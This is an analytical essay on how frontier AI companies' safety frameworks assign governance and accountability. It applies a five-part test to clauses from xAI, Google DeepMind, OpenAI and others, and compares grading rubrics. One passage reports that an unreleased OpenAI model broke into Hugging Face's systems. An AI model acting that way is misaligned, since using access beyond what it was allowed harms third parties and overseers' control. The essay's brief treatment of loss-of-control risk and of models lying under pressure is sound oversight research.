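# Governance and accountability sections in frontier AI safety frameworks: what counts as a concrete mechanism

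## Frontier safety frameworks and their governance sections

A frontier safety framework is a document in which a company that builds highly capable AI models explains how it will manage the most severe risks from them, such as helping someone make biological weapons or carry out large cyberattacks. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's the Frontier Safety Framework. Researchers compare them as documents of one kind, and "framework" is the common name.

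Most frameworks have a governance section, usually near the end, that covers who carries out the policy, who checks that they do, and who is accountable when they don't. The earlier sections consist largely of promises a company makes about its own future conduct, and keeping them may delay a product. Whether the company keeps them in that case depends a good deal on whether the governance section gives particular people real powers and duties or only expresses a wish to be responsible.

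### The four parts of a framework

The *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute grades AI companies on safety, divides frameworks into risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment (usually called mitigation) and risk governance. The division comes from SaferAI, another nonprofit. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) illustrates how the parts fit together.

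Risk identification means deciding which dangers to watch. OpenAI tracks three areas: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and the ability of AI to improve itself. For each area, its staff maintain a threat model, which describes how something a model can do could lead to severe harm. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars.

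Staff then assess the model by testing it against thresholds the company set in advance. OpenAI has two, High and Critical. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, quotes their definitions in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, and Critical if, for example, it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one.

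Mitigation is what the company does once a model crosses a threshold. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a model that reaches the High threshold. If a model reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development, even if it has no plans for release.

A framework commits a company to doing Y if its model can do X, but somebody has to judge whether the model has reached the High threshold and whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, in OpenAI's phrase. People can get these judgements wrong or bend them under pressure. The governance section specifies who makes them. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group with members from several departments, reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. Leadership can overrule the group, and a committee of the board oversees the process. The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI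 to remove leadership's power to overrule.

Short definitions of a frontier safety framework tend to leave out governance. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an assessment of twelve frameworks, describes them as policies on how companies "identify, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", which covers the other three parts. Yet one of its main complaints is about governance. It finds current frameworks "limited as accountability functions" because their commitments are so vague that outsiders struggle to predict what a company will do or to tell afterwards whether it kept its word.

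### The Seoul commitments

Frontier safety frameworks predate any international agreement about them. METR introduced the idea in 2023, Anthropic published the first version of its policy that September, and a handful of companies followed. At the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Signatories promised to publish a framework for severe risks by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Sixteen companies signed at the time and four more joined later.

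The *Frontier AI Safety Commitments* (2024), preserved in full in AGORA's copy, contain eight numbered commitments. The first five deal directly with risk, and parts of them are demanding. Under commitment IV, for instance, a company promises not to develop or deploy a model at all if it cannot keep the risks below its thresholds.

Commitment VI, a single sentence, covers governance. Signatories promise to adhere to the first five commitments, "including by developing and continuously reviewing internal accountability and governance frameworks", and to assign roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources for this purpose.

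The sentence does not require a company to fill any particular post or to separate the people who build a model from those who judge its risks. It does not mention boards, auditors or channels for employees to raise concerns, and the company alone decides what resources are sufficient. A developer could make its head of product solely responsible for risk, give that person one assistant, and still meet the wording.

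The two transparency commitments are a little more specific, though each has a loophole. Under commitment VII, companies tell the public how they are implementing the other commitments, except where this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the benefit for society. They should share more sensitive detail with trusted actors such as their home governments, "as appropriate". Under commitment VIII, they explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing the risks, the adequacy of the framework and the company's adherence to it. A company that involves no outsiders can therefore comply by saying so, though this still gives critics evidence they can cite.

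One can defend the looseness on the grounds that the signatories ranged from Amazon and Samsung to small start-ups, and no single organisation chart would have suited them all. The text also cites the "evolving state of the science" and lets companies change their approach if they explain the change publicly. The evolving science seems to me a better excuse for vague thresholds than for vague governance. In 2024 nobody quite knew how to measure whether a model could help build a weapon, but large companies had decades of experience with risk departments and internal auditors.

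Companies filled the gap as they saw fit. In its progress report for the Paris summit, OpenAI (2025) said its Safety Advisory Group provides "structured oversight and decision making".

### Who has published a framework

According to METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, twelve of the twenty signatories that promised to publish a framework had done so by December 2025. Six had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Of the other two, IBM had summarised its existing AI governance without addressing severe risks in a framework, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

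Several of the twelve companies have since issued new editions. The table updates METR's December list with later versions from the companies, the Future of Life Institute (evidence to 3 June 2026) and METR's *Published company policies* (which lists Anthropic's policy as version 3.4).

| Developer | Framework | Latest known edition |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | Version 3.4, 2026 |
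| Anthropic | Frontier Compliance Framework | March 2026 |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | Version 2, April 2025 |
| OpenAI | Frontier Governance Framework | May 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | Version 3.1, April 2026 |
| Meta | Advanced AI Scaling Framework | Version 2, April 2026 |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework | August 2025 |
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | On METR's list, December 2025 |
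| Cohere | Secure AI Frontier Model Framework | On METR's list, December 2025 |
| G42 | Frontier AI Safety Framework | On METR's list, December 2025 |
| Magic | AGI Readiness Policy | On METR's list, December 2025 |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | On METR's list, December 2025 |
| Naver | AI Safety Framework | On METR's list, December 2025 |
| NVIDIA | Frontier AI Risk Assessment | On METR's list, December 2025 |

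In June 2026, the Future of Life Institute found no public framework at Mistral, Z.ai, DeepSeek or Alibaba. Mistral and Z.ai, which signed as Zhipu, were by then about sixteen months past the deadline they had accepted in Seoul. DeepSeek and Alibaba never signed the Seoul commitments. Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba have signed a set of Chinese safety commitments, but these do not replace a company's own framework.

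Anthropic and OpenAI each have two documents because laws in California and the European Union now require some of this material. When OpenAI (2026) announced its second, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, it said that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation and covers practices that go beyond the law. The *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how OpenAI meets its regulatory obligations and has a chapter on how the company updates and assesses the document. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy reserves the term "catastrophic risk" for the most extreme harms, such as threats to human existence, while its Frontier Compliance Framework also includes single incidents that kill more than 50 people or cost $1 billion. To find out who is responsible for a given risk at Anthropic, a reader must first check which document covers it.

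OpenAI's entry may soon be out of date. The company began rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August 2026, after one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* adds that much of the old text dates from 2023 and that OpenAI's models are now approaching or crossing thresholds first set out there. On 28 September, OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify its newer practices (*Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*). By 18 November, it had described some of them in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). A model now needs to pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before it reaches customers. Version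 2 still appears to be the latest published edition, so OpenAI's practice has probably moved ahead of its published framework.

### What METR counts as accountability

METR identifies nine elements that recur in the twelve frameworks. Accountability is one of only three that it found in all twelve. Capability thresholds, the idea people most associate with these documents, appear in nine of the frameworks.

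All twelve companies get a tick for accountability, but the tick shows only that each company has written a passage on the subject. METR describes the conditions for halting deployment as "commitments to stop deploying" and the timing of evaluations as "concrete timelines", but it describes accountability as "intentions to implement both internal and external oversight mechanisms". A company therefore gets its tick for stating what oversight it intends to have. This is consistent with METR's aim, which is to collect what companies have written without grading them.

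METR's table counts passages the same even when they have little in common. Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, will appoint a member of staff to report to its board every quarter on the policy's progress. At Naver, a South Korean internet company, a working group decides which risks to raise with the board, and the board or its risk committee makes the final decision. In the passage METR quotes for Google DeepMind, the company "aims" to share information with government authorities if a model poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety.

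Some of the quotations are also out of date. The long passage from Anthropic comes from version 2.2 of its policy, and Anthropic has issued five versions since.

### Governance, accountability and the three lines

METR uses "accountability" to cover internal roles, outside scrutiny and publication together. It helps to separate accountability from governance, which is the arrangement of who decides and who checks. Accountability means that whoever decided has to answer to someone who can respond, for example by reversing the decision, removing the decision-maker or imposing a penalty.

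Cohere, a Canadian developer that sells to businesses, says who decides more clearly than many larger companies do. Its chief executive delegates to its chief scientist the final authority to determine whether products are safe and ready for customers. However, the passage that sets this out doesn't assign anyone inside Cohere to check the decision, and the chief scientist seems to answer for it only to the chief executive, who is also responsible for running the business. Cohere also publishes evaluation results, and customers may run their own tests. Publication helps people notice a bad decision but doesn't by itself give them any power over the person who made it, although customers can refuse to buy.

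Banks and other large firms often divide the work of managing risk among three groups, an arrangement called the three lines model. Suppose a product team wants to release a model that is good at finding flaws in software. The product team owns the risk, so it runs the tests, builds the safeguards and takes the blame if they fail. A risk team, which does not report to the head of product, challenges the case for release. It might object that the testers gave up too early, or that nobody seriously tried to get around the safeguards. Auditors check whether the product team ran the tests that the framework requires, and whether the risk team pressed its objections and got answers or just signed the form. The auditors report directly to the board, so neither team can tone down their findings first.

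Few of the passages that METR quotes describe all three. xAI writes of "designating risk owners", which corresponds to the product team's job in the example. NVIDIA goes further, reporting separate risk teams with the authority to intervene in development timelines and launch decisions, though it doesn't identify them. Microsoft places its framework under the company's general corporate governance, "including independent internal audit and board oversight", which is the passage's only mention of audit.

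Among official texts on frontier AI, the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to the model. The Code is voluntary and helps developers comply with the EU's AI Act. Under Measure 8.1, which METR also reproduces, signatories define who owns the severe risks, who supports and monitors the work on them, and who gives assurance that the work is adequate. These roles correspond fairly closely to the product team, the risk team and the auditors. The measure also includes oversight by a board or another suitable independent body. METR (2025) takes the same approach in an example framework that developers can adapt, with headings for defining responsibilities, allocating resources and promoting a healthy risk culture.

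This is much more than commitment VI contains, but the provision for auditors is weak. Signatories spread the responsibilities across several levels of the company, and the Code includes internal and external auditors only "if available". Under that wording, a developer with no audit department can assign assurance to someone else.

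## What separates a mechanism from a statement of intent

A company can earn METR's tick for accountability with a sentence about the oversight it hopes to have. To tell a mechanism from a statement of intent, a reader has to check what the sentence commits people to do. Suppose a framework contained this clause: when a model reaches the High threshold in biology, the head of risk must report to the board's safety committee within five working days on whether the safeguards are good enough. The company may not release the model until the committee approves the report in writing, and it must keep the report and the approval for an outside auditor.

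The clause is invented, but it has the five elements a reader should look for. It specifies a particular person who must act (the actor), an event that obliges them to act (the trigger), a task they could fail to carry out (the duty), how their conclusion affects what the company may do next (the effect), and documents that someone else can check (the record). A provision is a mechanism if it states all five, and a statement of intent if it announces an aim and leaves most of them open.

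### Where the five parts come from

This working definition has no official standing and combines criteria from three studies of company promises. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposed 21 indicators for judging frameworks but did not grade any real ones. SaferAI's *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* later graded twelve frameworks using 65 criteria of its own. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored sixteen companies on their promises to the US government, most of them made in 2023.

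| Part | What the provision must state | Published criteria that support it |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Which person or body acts | Alaga and colleagues ask whether it is clear who implements the framework and who oversees them. SaferAI asks for an owner for each risk. |
| Trigger | Which event or date sets off the duty | SaferAI asks for procedures in case of incidents, and for tests both at fixed intervals and after set increases in computing power. |
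| Duty | What the actor must do, in terms that make failure possible | Wang and colleagues ask for a specific goal and for the evidence that would show completion. SaferAI gives "we may consider" a lower score than "we will". |
| Effect | What the finding changes | SaferAI asks for a pause if safeguards fall short of the required level. Alaga and colleagues ask whether the product team, for instance, can interfere with the people who carry out the framework. |
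| Record | What lets others check afterwards | Alaga and colleagues ask for audits of how the company implements its framework, and for published results. Wang and colleagues ask for disclosures that the public can verify. |

All three studies cover what a company has promised and how anyone could check, but none explicitly addresses what a reviewer's finding changes. SaferAI's criterion on pausing comes closest, though it covers safeguards that miss a set level, not critical reports from a committee or an auditor. The test should still include the effect of a finding, because otherwise a company could release a model the same day a reviewer documented an alarming problem, without breaking any of its promises.

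A clause in Amazon's framework meets most of the test. In the passage that SaferAI quotes, the team that runs the evaluations must report any result above Amazon's critical threshold to senior leadership. The report goes to the executive in charge of model development, the chief security officer and the lawyers. The clause specifies the actor, trigger and duty, and the report is a record, at least for people inside Amazon. The passage does not specify what the three recipients must then do. A fair reader would check the rest of the framework before marking that part as missing, since a company can spread one procedure over several sections.

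The White House commitments contain a pure statement of intent, in which companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams". Wang and colleagues found that the commitments gave no criteria for deciding whether a company had done enough, so they first had to write thirty yes-or-no indicators. The indicator for this sentence was simply whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams, and it is hard to say what a company would have to do to fail it.

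### From "would" to "may" at xAI

xAI, which develops the Grok models, has rewritten the same list of emergency steps several times, so a reader can compare the wordings line by line. The list covers what the company does on learning of an imminent threat of serious harm, including loss of control over an AI system. In a draft framework dated 20 February 2025, xAI (2025) wrote that it "would immediately notify and cooperate with relevant law enforcement agencies". In the edition of 20 August, xAI (2025) changed this to "If we determine it is warranted, we may notify and cooperate".

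xAI has since replaced the August text. It had renamed the document the *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* by the end of December (xAI, 2025), and it put a further edition into effect on 30 June 2026 (xAI, 2026).

| Step | February 2025 draft | August 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorities | Would notify law enforcement immediately | May notify law enforcement, if xAI decides it is warranted | Will send authorities the incident report when the law requires it |
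| User accounts involved | Would take steps to revoke access | May take steps to revoke access | May take steps to revoke access |
| Dangerous system | Would shut it down temporarily | May shut it down temporarily | May shut it down temporarily |
| Post-mortem | Would perform one | May perform one | May perform one |

The actor is xAI as a whole throughout, and the trigger hardly changed between February and August, but the duty to act was removed. Under the August wording, xAI could learn of an imminent attack, decide that a call to the police was warranted, not make the call, and still be following its framework.

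In the February draft, xAI introduced the list with the words "including potentially the following steps", so it firmly promised only to take steps of some kind. In August, even that promise became "we may take steps such as the following". The wording became weaker on balance, but SaferAI, which drew attention to the change, overstates how firm the February commitments were when it presents this as a move from commitments to discretion. The August edition does cover current models, whereas xAI expected the February draft to apply only to future models not yet in development, which left out every version of Grok then in use.

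In its February draft, xAI said it "will" have both its own staff and qualified outsiders test Grok's safeguards by attacking them. The August version doesn't include this promise, although xAI reported there that independent assessors had tested its models' hacking skills. In February, xAI also planned to designate "risk owners", for example one each for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. In August, it wrote instead that "we integrate the approach of designating risk owners". This wording is in the present tense rather than the future, but it omits the three areas, and an outsider can't tell from it whether anyone holds the job.

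The June 2026 edition is firmer in places. xAI now promises to investigate the causes and effects of critical incidents. Its promise to send reports to the authorities has a trigger, a recipient and a deadline, but the law sets all three, so the promise adds little to what xAI would have to do anyway. An incident report also serves a different purpose from a call to the police while there is still time to prevent the harm.

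### Google DeepMind's three councils

Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as SaferAI quotes it, named three bodies: the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council, the Google DeepMind Responsibility and Safety Council, "and/or" the Google Trust & Compliance Council. In version 3.0, Google DeepMind replaced the names with "appropriate governance function", which does not identify a specific actor. SaferAI lowered the company's score for advice and challenge as a result.

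When a framework names a governance body, a journalist or a member of parliament can ask whether that body, such as the AGI Safety Council, met before a release and what it concluded, and a former member can say that it never met. Outsiders can't ask such specific questions when the framework refers only to an appropriate governance function. Still, version 2.0 was some way from describing a mechanism, because the "and/or" allowed any one of the councils to do the work, and a council's name doesn't show what powers it has.

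The edit could be innocent, since large companies reorganise often and a general phrase doesn't go out of date. SaferAI acknowledges that a company may simplify its public documents while improving its internal practices. If frequent reorganisation was the reason, Google DeepMind could have kept the names in a dated annex and updated them as needed.

The same revision also weakened the duty to update safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. According to SaferAI's comparison, version 2.0 committed Google DeepMind to updating its safety cases through adversarial testing and revised threat models. Under version 3.0, they "may be updated if deemed necessary" by monitoring after release. The comparison does not cover version 3.1, which Google DeepMind has since issued.

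### Hard cases

A safety committee counts as a concrete mechanism only if the framework specifies what the committee must do, not just who sits on it. Similarly, SaferAI gave Microsoft only 25% on its criterion for an executive risk officer because the company's framework does not clearly define what its Chief Responsible AI Officer is responsible for. A committee doesn't need a veto, however. Its findings still have an effect if the chief executive must respond to its objections in writing before a release and the board receives both the objections and the response.

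A commitment can use firm verbs and still require very little. In the June 2026 edition of its framework, xAI promises that it "will take appropriate measures" to make sure its models' large-scale risks are acceptable before it goes ahead. It then lists what it "may" do: restrict some functions to trusted users, add controls for certain kinds of customer, or repeat the assessment. Because xAI decides both which measures are appropriate and which risks are acceptable, almost no release would break the promise.

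The word "may" can strengthen or weaken a framework, depending on who gains the choice. OpenAI's framework, in a passage that SaferAI quotes, says the board "may reverse a decision" by the company's leadership, which gives power to the body that does the checking. In xAI's list, "may" gives a way out to the company that outsiders want to check. Counting the uses of "may" in a framework is therefore a poor way to grade it.

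Some commitments are promises to write the real commitment later. The first draft from xAI (2025), dated 10 February 2025, included a plan to release an updated version within three months. xAI published the update on 20 August, more than six months after the draft. The promise was fairly good because it had a deadline that anyone could check, but nothing at xAI had to wait for the new version. A company could fix this by promising not to release a model above a certain capability until it has published the missing policy.

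Deferred commitments are much harder to use when they have no date. In the February draft, xAI left its thresholds for "a future version" and included a table of placeholders, such as "X% (e.g. 30%)" on Cybench, a test of hacking skill. SaferAI later observed that Grok 4 exceeded the cyber thresholds in the draft and that xAI had removed them from the final text. However, the 30% was only an example, so xAI had not yet set a limit for Grok 4 to exceed. In August, xAI set two thresholds and said it planned to add more, again without saying when.

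The last hard case is a detailed process that management can skip. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has defined tasks and receives written reports, but the framework allows OpenAI's leadership to decide without the group's participation. SaferAI gives OpenAI 90% for having such a committee and 50% for the ability to challenge management. An exception like this needs to pass the five-part test itself. If leadership can skip the process whenever it wants, the process is optional. A rule that let leadership bypass the group only in an emergency, and required it to explain itself to the board within a day, would leave the process largely intact.

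### Described, existing, operating and adequate

A clause that passes the test shows only that the company has described a mechanism. Readers can easily take it to show three further things: that the mechanism exists (somebody holds the post and the committee has members), that it operates (people did what the clause requires when the trigger was met), and, the strongest claim, that it is adequate (the risk stays acceptably low if everyone does their part).

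The text of a framework is enough to show that it describes a mechanism. To confirm that the mechanism exists, an outsider would want something like a letter of appointment or a committee's terms of reference. To confirm that it is used, they would want minutes or a decision that changed because of a review. Even flawless minutes can't show that the mechanism is adequate, because that takes a judgement about the risk itself.

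SaferAI's scores assess only what companies write down, as SaferAI acknowledges. They may be too low for a careful company with thin documents and too high for a company that does not do what its documents promise. Outsiders cannot tell these companies apart without independent audits. The criteria also do not measure the quality of a company's commitments, so a company can gain marks for promising an external audit and then choose auditors who lack the expertise to find problems.

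Wang and colleagues searched for public evidence, up to the end of 2024, that companies had done what they promised the White House. The average score was 53%. For protecting model weights (the numerical values that make up a trained model) from theft, the average was 17%, and eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero. A zero means that the search found no adequate public documentation, so a company with weak security and a company with good security that it didn't disclose would get the same score. This is the practical reason for including a record in the test.

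A precisely worded commitment can still be inadequate. In August 2025, xAI made release conditional on a model being dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie. Anyone with access to the model could check this, but a model that lied in 49% of cases would pass. AI Lab Watch's post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* also objects that MASK "has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment", the danger that a model pursues harmful aims of its own. If that is right, xAI's rule does almost nothing about the risk it is listed under.

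### Does vague wording defeat accountability?

The argument that it does has four premises:

1. Outsiders can hold a company to a commitment only if they can tell whether the company has kept it.
2. They can tell this only if some conduct would clearly count as breaking it.
3. Discretionary language rules out no conduct, because a company that "may" act also keeps its word by doing nothing.
4. Nobody else, such as an auditor with inside access, makes up for what outsiders cannot see.

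Outsiders cannot hold a company to a commitment written in discretionary language because they cannot show that the company broke it, though they can still call its behaviour reckless.

Alaga and colleagues support the second premise by observing that two people can read an imprecise commitment and disagree about what the company has promised. For example, SaferAI cites Grok 4 as a failure to follow through, because xAI released the model without a model card (a public summary of a model's tests and limits) after committing to share evaluation results. But in the February draft, the list that includes those results begins with "we may publish", and the draft covered only models not yet in development at the time. xAI could therefore reply that it had promised nothing for Grok 4, and a careful reader could defend either interpretation.

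The third premise holds for a bare "may" but is too strong for words like "appropriate" or "reasonable". Experts can agree that some measures are plainly inappropriate, so a promise to take appropriate measures rules out a few things. It rules out less when the company is the only judge, as in "if we determine it is warranted".

The fourth premise is the easiest for a company to make false. SaferAI accepts that third-party auditing can provide accountability without firm public commitments, since an auditor can look at what the company does, and some of SaferAI's criteria reward this. But the audit would have to cover the substance of the company's practices, because auditors who checked only whether xAI complied with its August list of emergency steps would have nothing to report, whatever xAI had done.

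### The case for flexible wording

The main reply is that rigid commitments distort the assessment of risk. SaferAI mentions it briefly, citing a post by Holden Karnofsky on version 3 of Anthropic's policy, the version in which Anthropic gave up its promise to pause unilaterally. Set out in steps, the reasoning would run roughly as follows:

1. Companies have to write their rules before they know which capabilities will prove dangerous or how to measure them.
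2. Some of the rules will therefore demand a drastic and costly step when the real risk is small.
3. The staff who assess a model know which finding would force that step.
4. Under pressure, they will lean towards the finding that avoids it.

A rigid rule can make a company's assessment of the risk less accurate, and every later decision depends on that assessment. For example, a company might commit to stop training if a model passes a certain biology test. If the test turns out to be easy and the model passes, people at the company have a strong reason to argue that the model didn't really pass, rather than admit that they chose a bad test.

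The first two premises are hard to dispute. The fourth is a plausible claim about human behaviour, but a loose rule doesn't remove the temptation it describes. A team that wants to release a model will find it easier to judge the evidence acceptable if nobody wrote down beforehand which results would be worrying. If pressure distorts assessments, that is also a reason to assign them to people who wouldn't be hurt by a delay, and the framework has to name those people to do so.

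Competition is a second argument for flexibility. SaferAI reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has noted that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage if its rivals go ahead with weaker safeguards. A company can address this worry precisely by stating which action by a rival would release it from which duty. SaferAI's concern about such clauses is that each company's standard then depends on the others', so all the companies can lower their standards together. Better drafting would not answer this objection, because it is about what the rule permits.

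Both arguments for flexibility apply mainly to rules that fix an outcome, and much less to rules that fix a procedure. xAI could keep complete freedom to decide whether to shut down a dangerous system and still promise that a named officer will make the decision within a day and write down the reasons. Making that promise requires no assumptions about future science, and keeping it would let an auditor or a regulator find out what happened. SaferAI's results suggest that companies could write better procedural promises now. A company that copied its peers' best governance provision on every criterion would score 75% on governance, against a median of 20%.

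Companies have a reason to avoid even procedural promises, because detailed commitments can expose them to legal liability. In California, a large developer can now face a fine of up to $1 million for violating its own framework. SaferAI argues that this exposure is part of the accountability that frameworks are supposed to provide. That seems right in principle, but a cautious company lawyer will still prefer "may" to "will".

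### Frameworks for learning and frameworks for accountability

Part of the disagreement comes from different ideas about what a framework is for. SaferAI distinguishes two functions. A framework can guide internal learning by recording how the company currently manages risk and leaving room to change as people understand more. It can also create external accountability by giving regulators, investors and the public specific commitments to check. Discretionary language and deferred commitments may suit the first function but hinder the second.

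SaferAI finds that current frameworks look more like tools for experimenting with risk management, while lawmakers increasingly treat them as ways to hold companies accountable. It does not say which function frameworks should serve. A company may reasonably publish a framework as a record of work in progress, but it should not then cite the same document as proof that outsiders can hold it to its commitments.

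A company's need to learn does not justify every loose clause, either. A company that wanted room to learn would keep its early thresholds flexible but commit firmly to studying its own mistakes. In August 2025, xAI instead fixed two numerical thresholds and made both the post-mortem after a serious event and any use of its lessons optional. In June 2026, xAI added a promise to investigate critical incidents, which partly addresses the problem, but the post-mortem is still something that xAI "may" do.

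## How critics grade governance sections

Several outside groups now grade companies' frameworks as sets of promises, whether or not the companies intended them that way. Press reports tend to quote the final grade, which means little unless readers know how it was calculated. For instance, one group scores only the wording of a policy, while another also considers a company's safety research, treatment of whistleblowers and work for the military.

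### The rubric from the Centre for the Governance of AI

Alaga and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, designed their 2024 rubric so that governments, academics and civil society could judge frameworks in the same terms. They group its 21 indicators under seven criteria, and the criteria under three questions.

| Question | Criteria |
|---|---|
| Would the framework keep risks acceptable if the company followed it? | Credibility, robustness |
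| Will the company follow it? | Feasibility, compliance, empowerment |
| Can outsiders be confident of both? | Transparency, external scrutiny |

Six of the indicators bear most directly on governance. Suppose a framework requires a biology test before every release. *Ownership* is about whether a particular team is responsible for running the test, since a task that involves several departments can easily end up assigned to none of them. *Incentives* are what the team stands to gain or lose. A bonus for launching on time discourages testing, while recognition for careful work or a penalty for skipping the test encourages it. *Monitoring* means the company keeps track of whether the team runs the test, perhaps through drills or a protected channel for whistleblowers. *Oversight* means specific people supervise the whole arrangement, ideally people who don't run the tests themselves.

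Those four indicators make up the compliance criterion. Under empowerment, *autonomy* means protection from interference, for example by a head of product who wants the test cut short. Under external scrutiny, *implementation audits* are regular checks by outsiders on whether the company has put its framework into practice. A separate indicator covers expert review of whether the framework would work if everyone followed it.

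Graders mark a framework from A to F on each criterion, based on how fully it meets the criterion, how much room for improvement it leaves, and whether the effort matches the stakes. The scale is strict enough that a framework gets a C if it satisfies the core of the criterion but the company's effort falls just short of what a possible catastrophe calls for.

The paper's only table of grades covers five hypothetical frameworks, so it isn't evidence about the quality of any particular company's framework. Alaga and colleagues suggest three ways to grade real ones. Researchers could survey experts, ideally more than twenty. They could run a Delphi study, in which experts submit grades, read each other's anonymised reasons, discuss them and then revise their grades. Or a company could let auditors read confidential documents and interview staff. Alaga and colleagues think audits would be particularly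 useful for judging four of the criteria, including compliance and empowerment. Governance is therefore among the hardest things to judge from the published text alone.

The paper also advises against a single overall grade, because the criteria are not equally important. A framework with an F for credibility and robustness would deserve no praise even if it had an A for everything else. For anyone who insists on one number, a footnote offers a possible formula:

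(weight 1 × effectiveness) × (weight 2 × adherence) × (weight 3 × assurance)

An advantage of multiplying the scores instead of adding them is that a company with no intention of following its framework gets an adherence score, and therefore a total, close to zero, however good the document. But the weights in this formula don't affect the ranking, because they multiply every company's total by the same number. To make adherence count for more than the other two scores, a grader would have to raise the adherence score to a higher power.

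### SaferAI's percentages

SaferAI's study, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, grades companies, starting from risk management standards outside AI. In 2025, Siméon Campos and colleagues proposed a risk management framework for frontier AI that borrows from aviation, nuclear power and banking. Campos and two of his co-authors also worked on the grading study, so SaferAI is largely grading companies against its own idea of good practice.

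Under the approach of Campos and colleagues, a company first states the most risk it will accept, such as a chance of less than 1% a year of causing over $500 million in damage. The company can't observe that chance directly, so it chooses indicators it can measure. A *key risk indicator* is a proxy for the danger, such as a model's score on a test of hacking skill. A *key control indicator* is a proxy for the strength of the safeguards, such as the share of attempts to bypass them that succeed. The company then pairs the two, so that once the model scores above a certain level on the hacking test, no more than a certain share of bypass attempts may succeed. It has to argue, from a step-by-step account of how harm could occur, that each pair keeps the remaining risk below the stated maximum. If it can't make the safeguards strong enough, it pauses.

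Governance in this scheme is meant to stop competition from gradually weakening the scheme's other parts. A company under pressure to launch could raise the permitted share of successful attacks from 1% to 5%, so someone independent needs to be able to object.

SaferAI turned the scheme into 65 criteria, each with a checklist. Grading twelve frameworks takes 780 scores, each chosen from seven values.

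| Score | What the framework contains on the criterion |
|---|---|
| 0% | No mention |
| 10% | A bare acknowledgement, with almost no detail |
| 25% | A partial treatment with sparse detail |
| 50% | A structured approach with important gaps |
| 75% | Substantial detail with minor gaps |
| 90% | A comprehensive and mature approach |
| 100% | The highest possible standard |

The steps are smaller at the ends because SaferAI thinks that distinguishing no mention from a bare mention takes more precision than distinguishing two middling passages. A judgement call therefore affects a company's score most in the middle of the scale. SaferAI accepts that the line between 25% and 50% is not always clear, and the grader's choice between them doubles or halves the score.

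SaferAI marks down discretionary language but sets no fixed deduction, and the penalty can be mild. xAI's list of emergency steps scored 50% for escalation procedures, even in the version that says only that xAI "may" take them. Anthropic also scored 50%, and OpenAI scored 25%. The scale gives higher scores for detail, and a list of possible steps contains more detail than a short, firm promise.

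One researcher scored the first three parts of every framework and another scored governance. Two more then reviewed all the scores for consistency. The team published over 100,000 words of reasoning, including the quotation behind each score, so a company that thinks it deserved 50% for a clause can point to the exact sentence it disagrees with. None of the other graders described here gives readers as much detail for challenging its reading of the frameworks.

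| Company | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 34% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 33% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 18% |
| NVIDIA | 23% | 16% |
| Amazon | 21% | 18% |
| Naver | 18% | 10% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% |
| Meta | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 20% |
| Magic | 10% | 11% |
| Cohere | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 20% | 18% |
| Best existing provision on every criterion | 75% | 54% |

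Governance has the highest ceiling of the four parts and the widest gap between ceiling and median. SaferAI suggests this is because companies can borrow governance practices from older industries, while methods for measuring some of the risks may not exist yet. No real company scored the 75%, though, and SaferAI warns that a practice that works at one company may not work at another.

Companies outside the leading five developers hold the highest score on 16 of the 65 criteria. The leaders may have something to learn from them, but SaferAI also suggests that companies with weaker models may write more ambitious commitments because they face less pressure to carry them out.

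Two of the scores need caveats. Anthropic's 49% is for version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it replaced in February 2026, after the assessment had closed, so the figure does not describe its present policy. SaferAI discloses that it helped write the framework of G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates that came second on governance. G42's score is therefore weak evidence about how it would have written its framework alone. The graders need not have been biased, because people who have the checklist in mind will naturally write a document that satisfies it.

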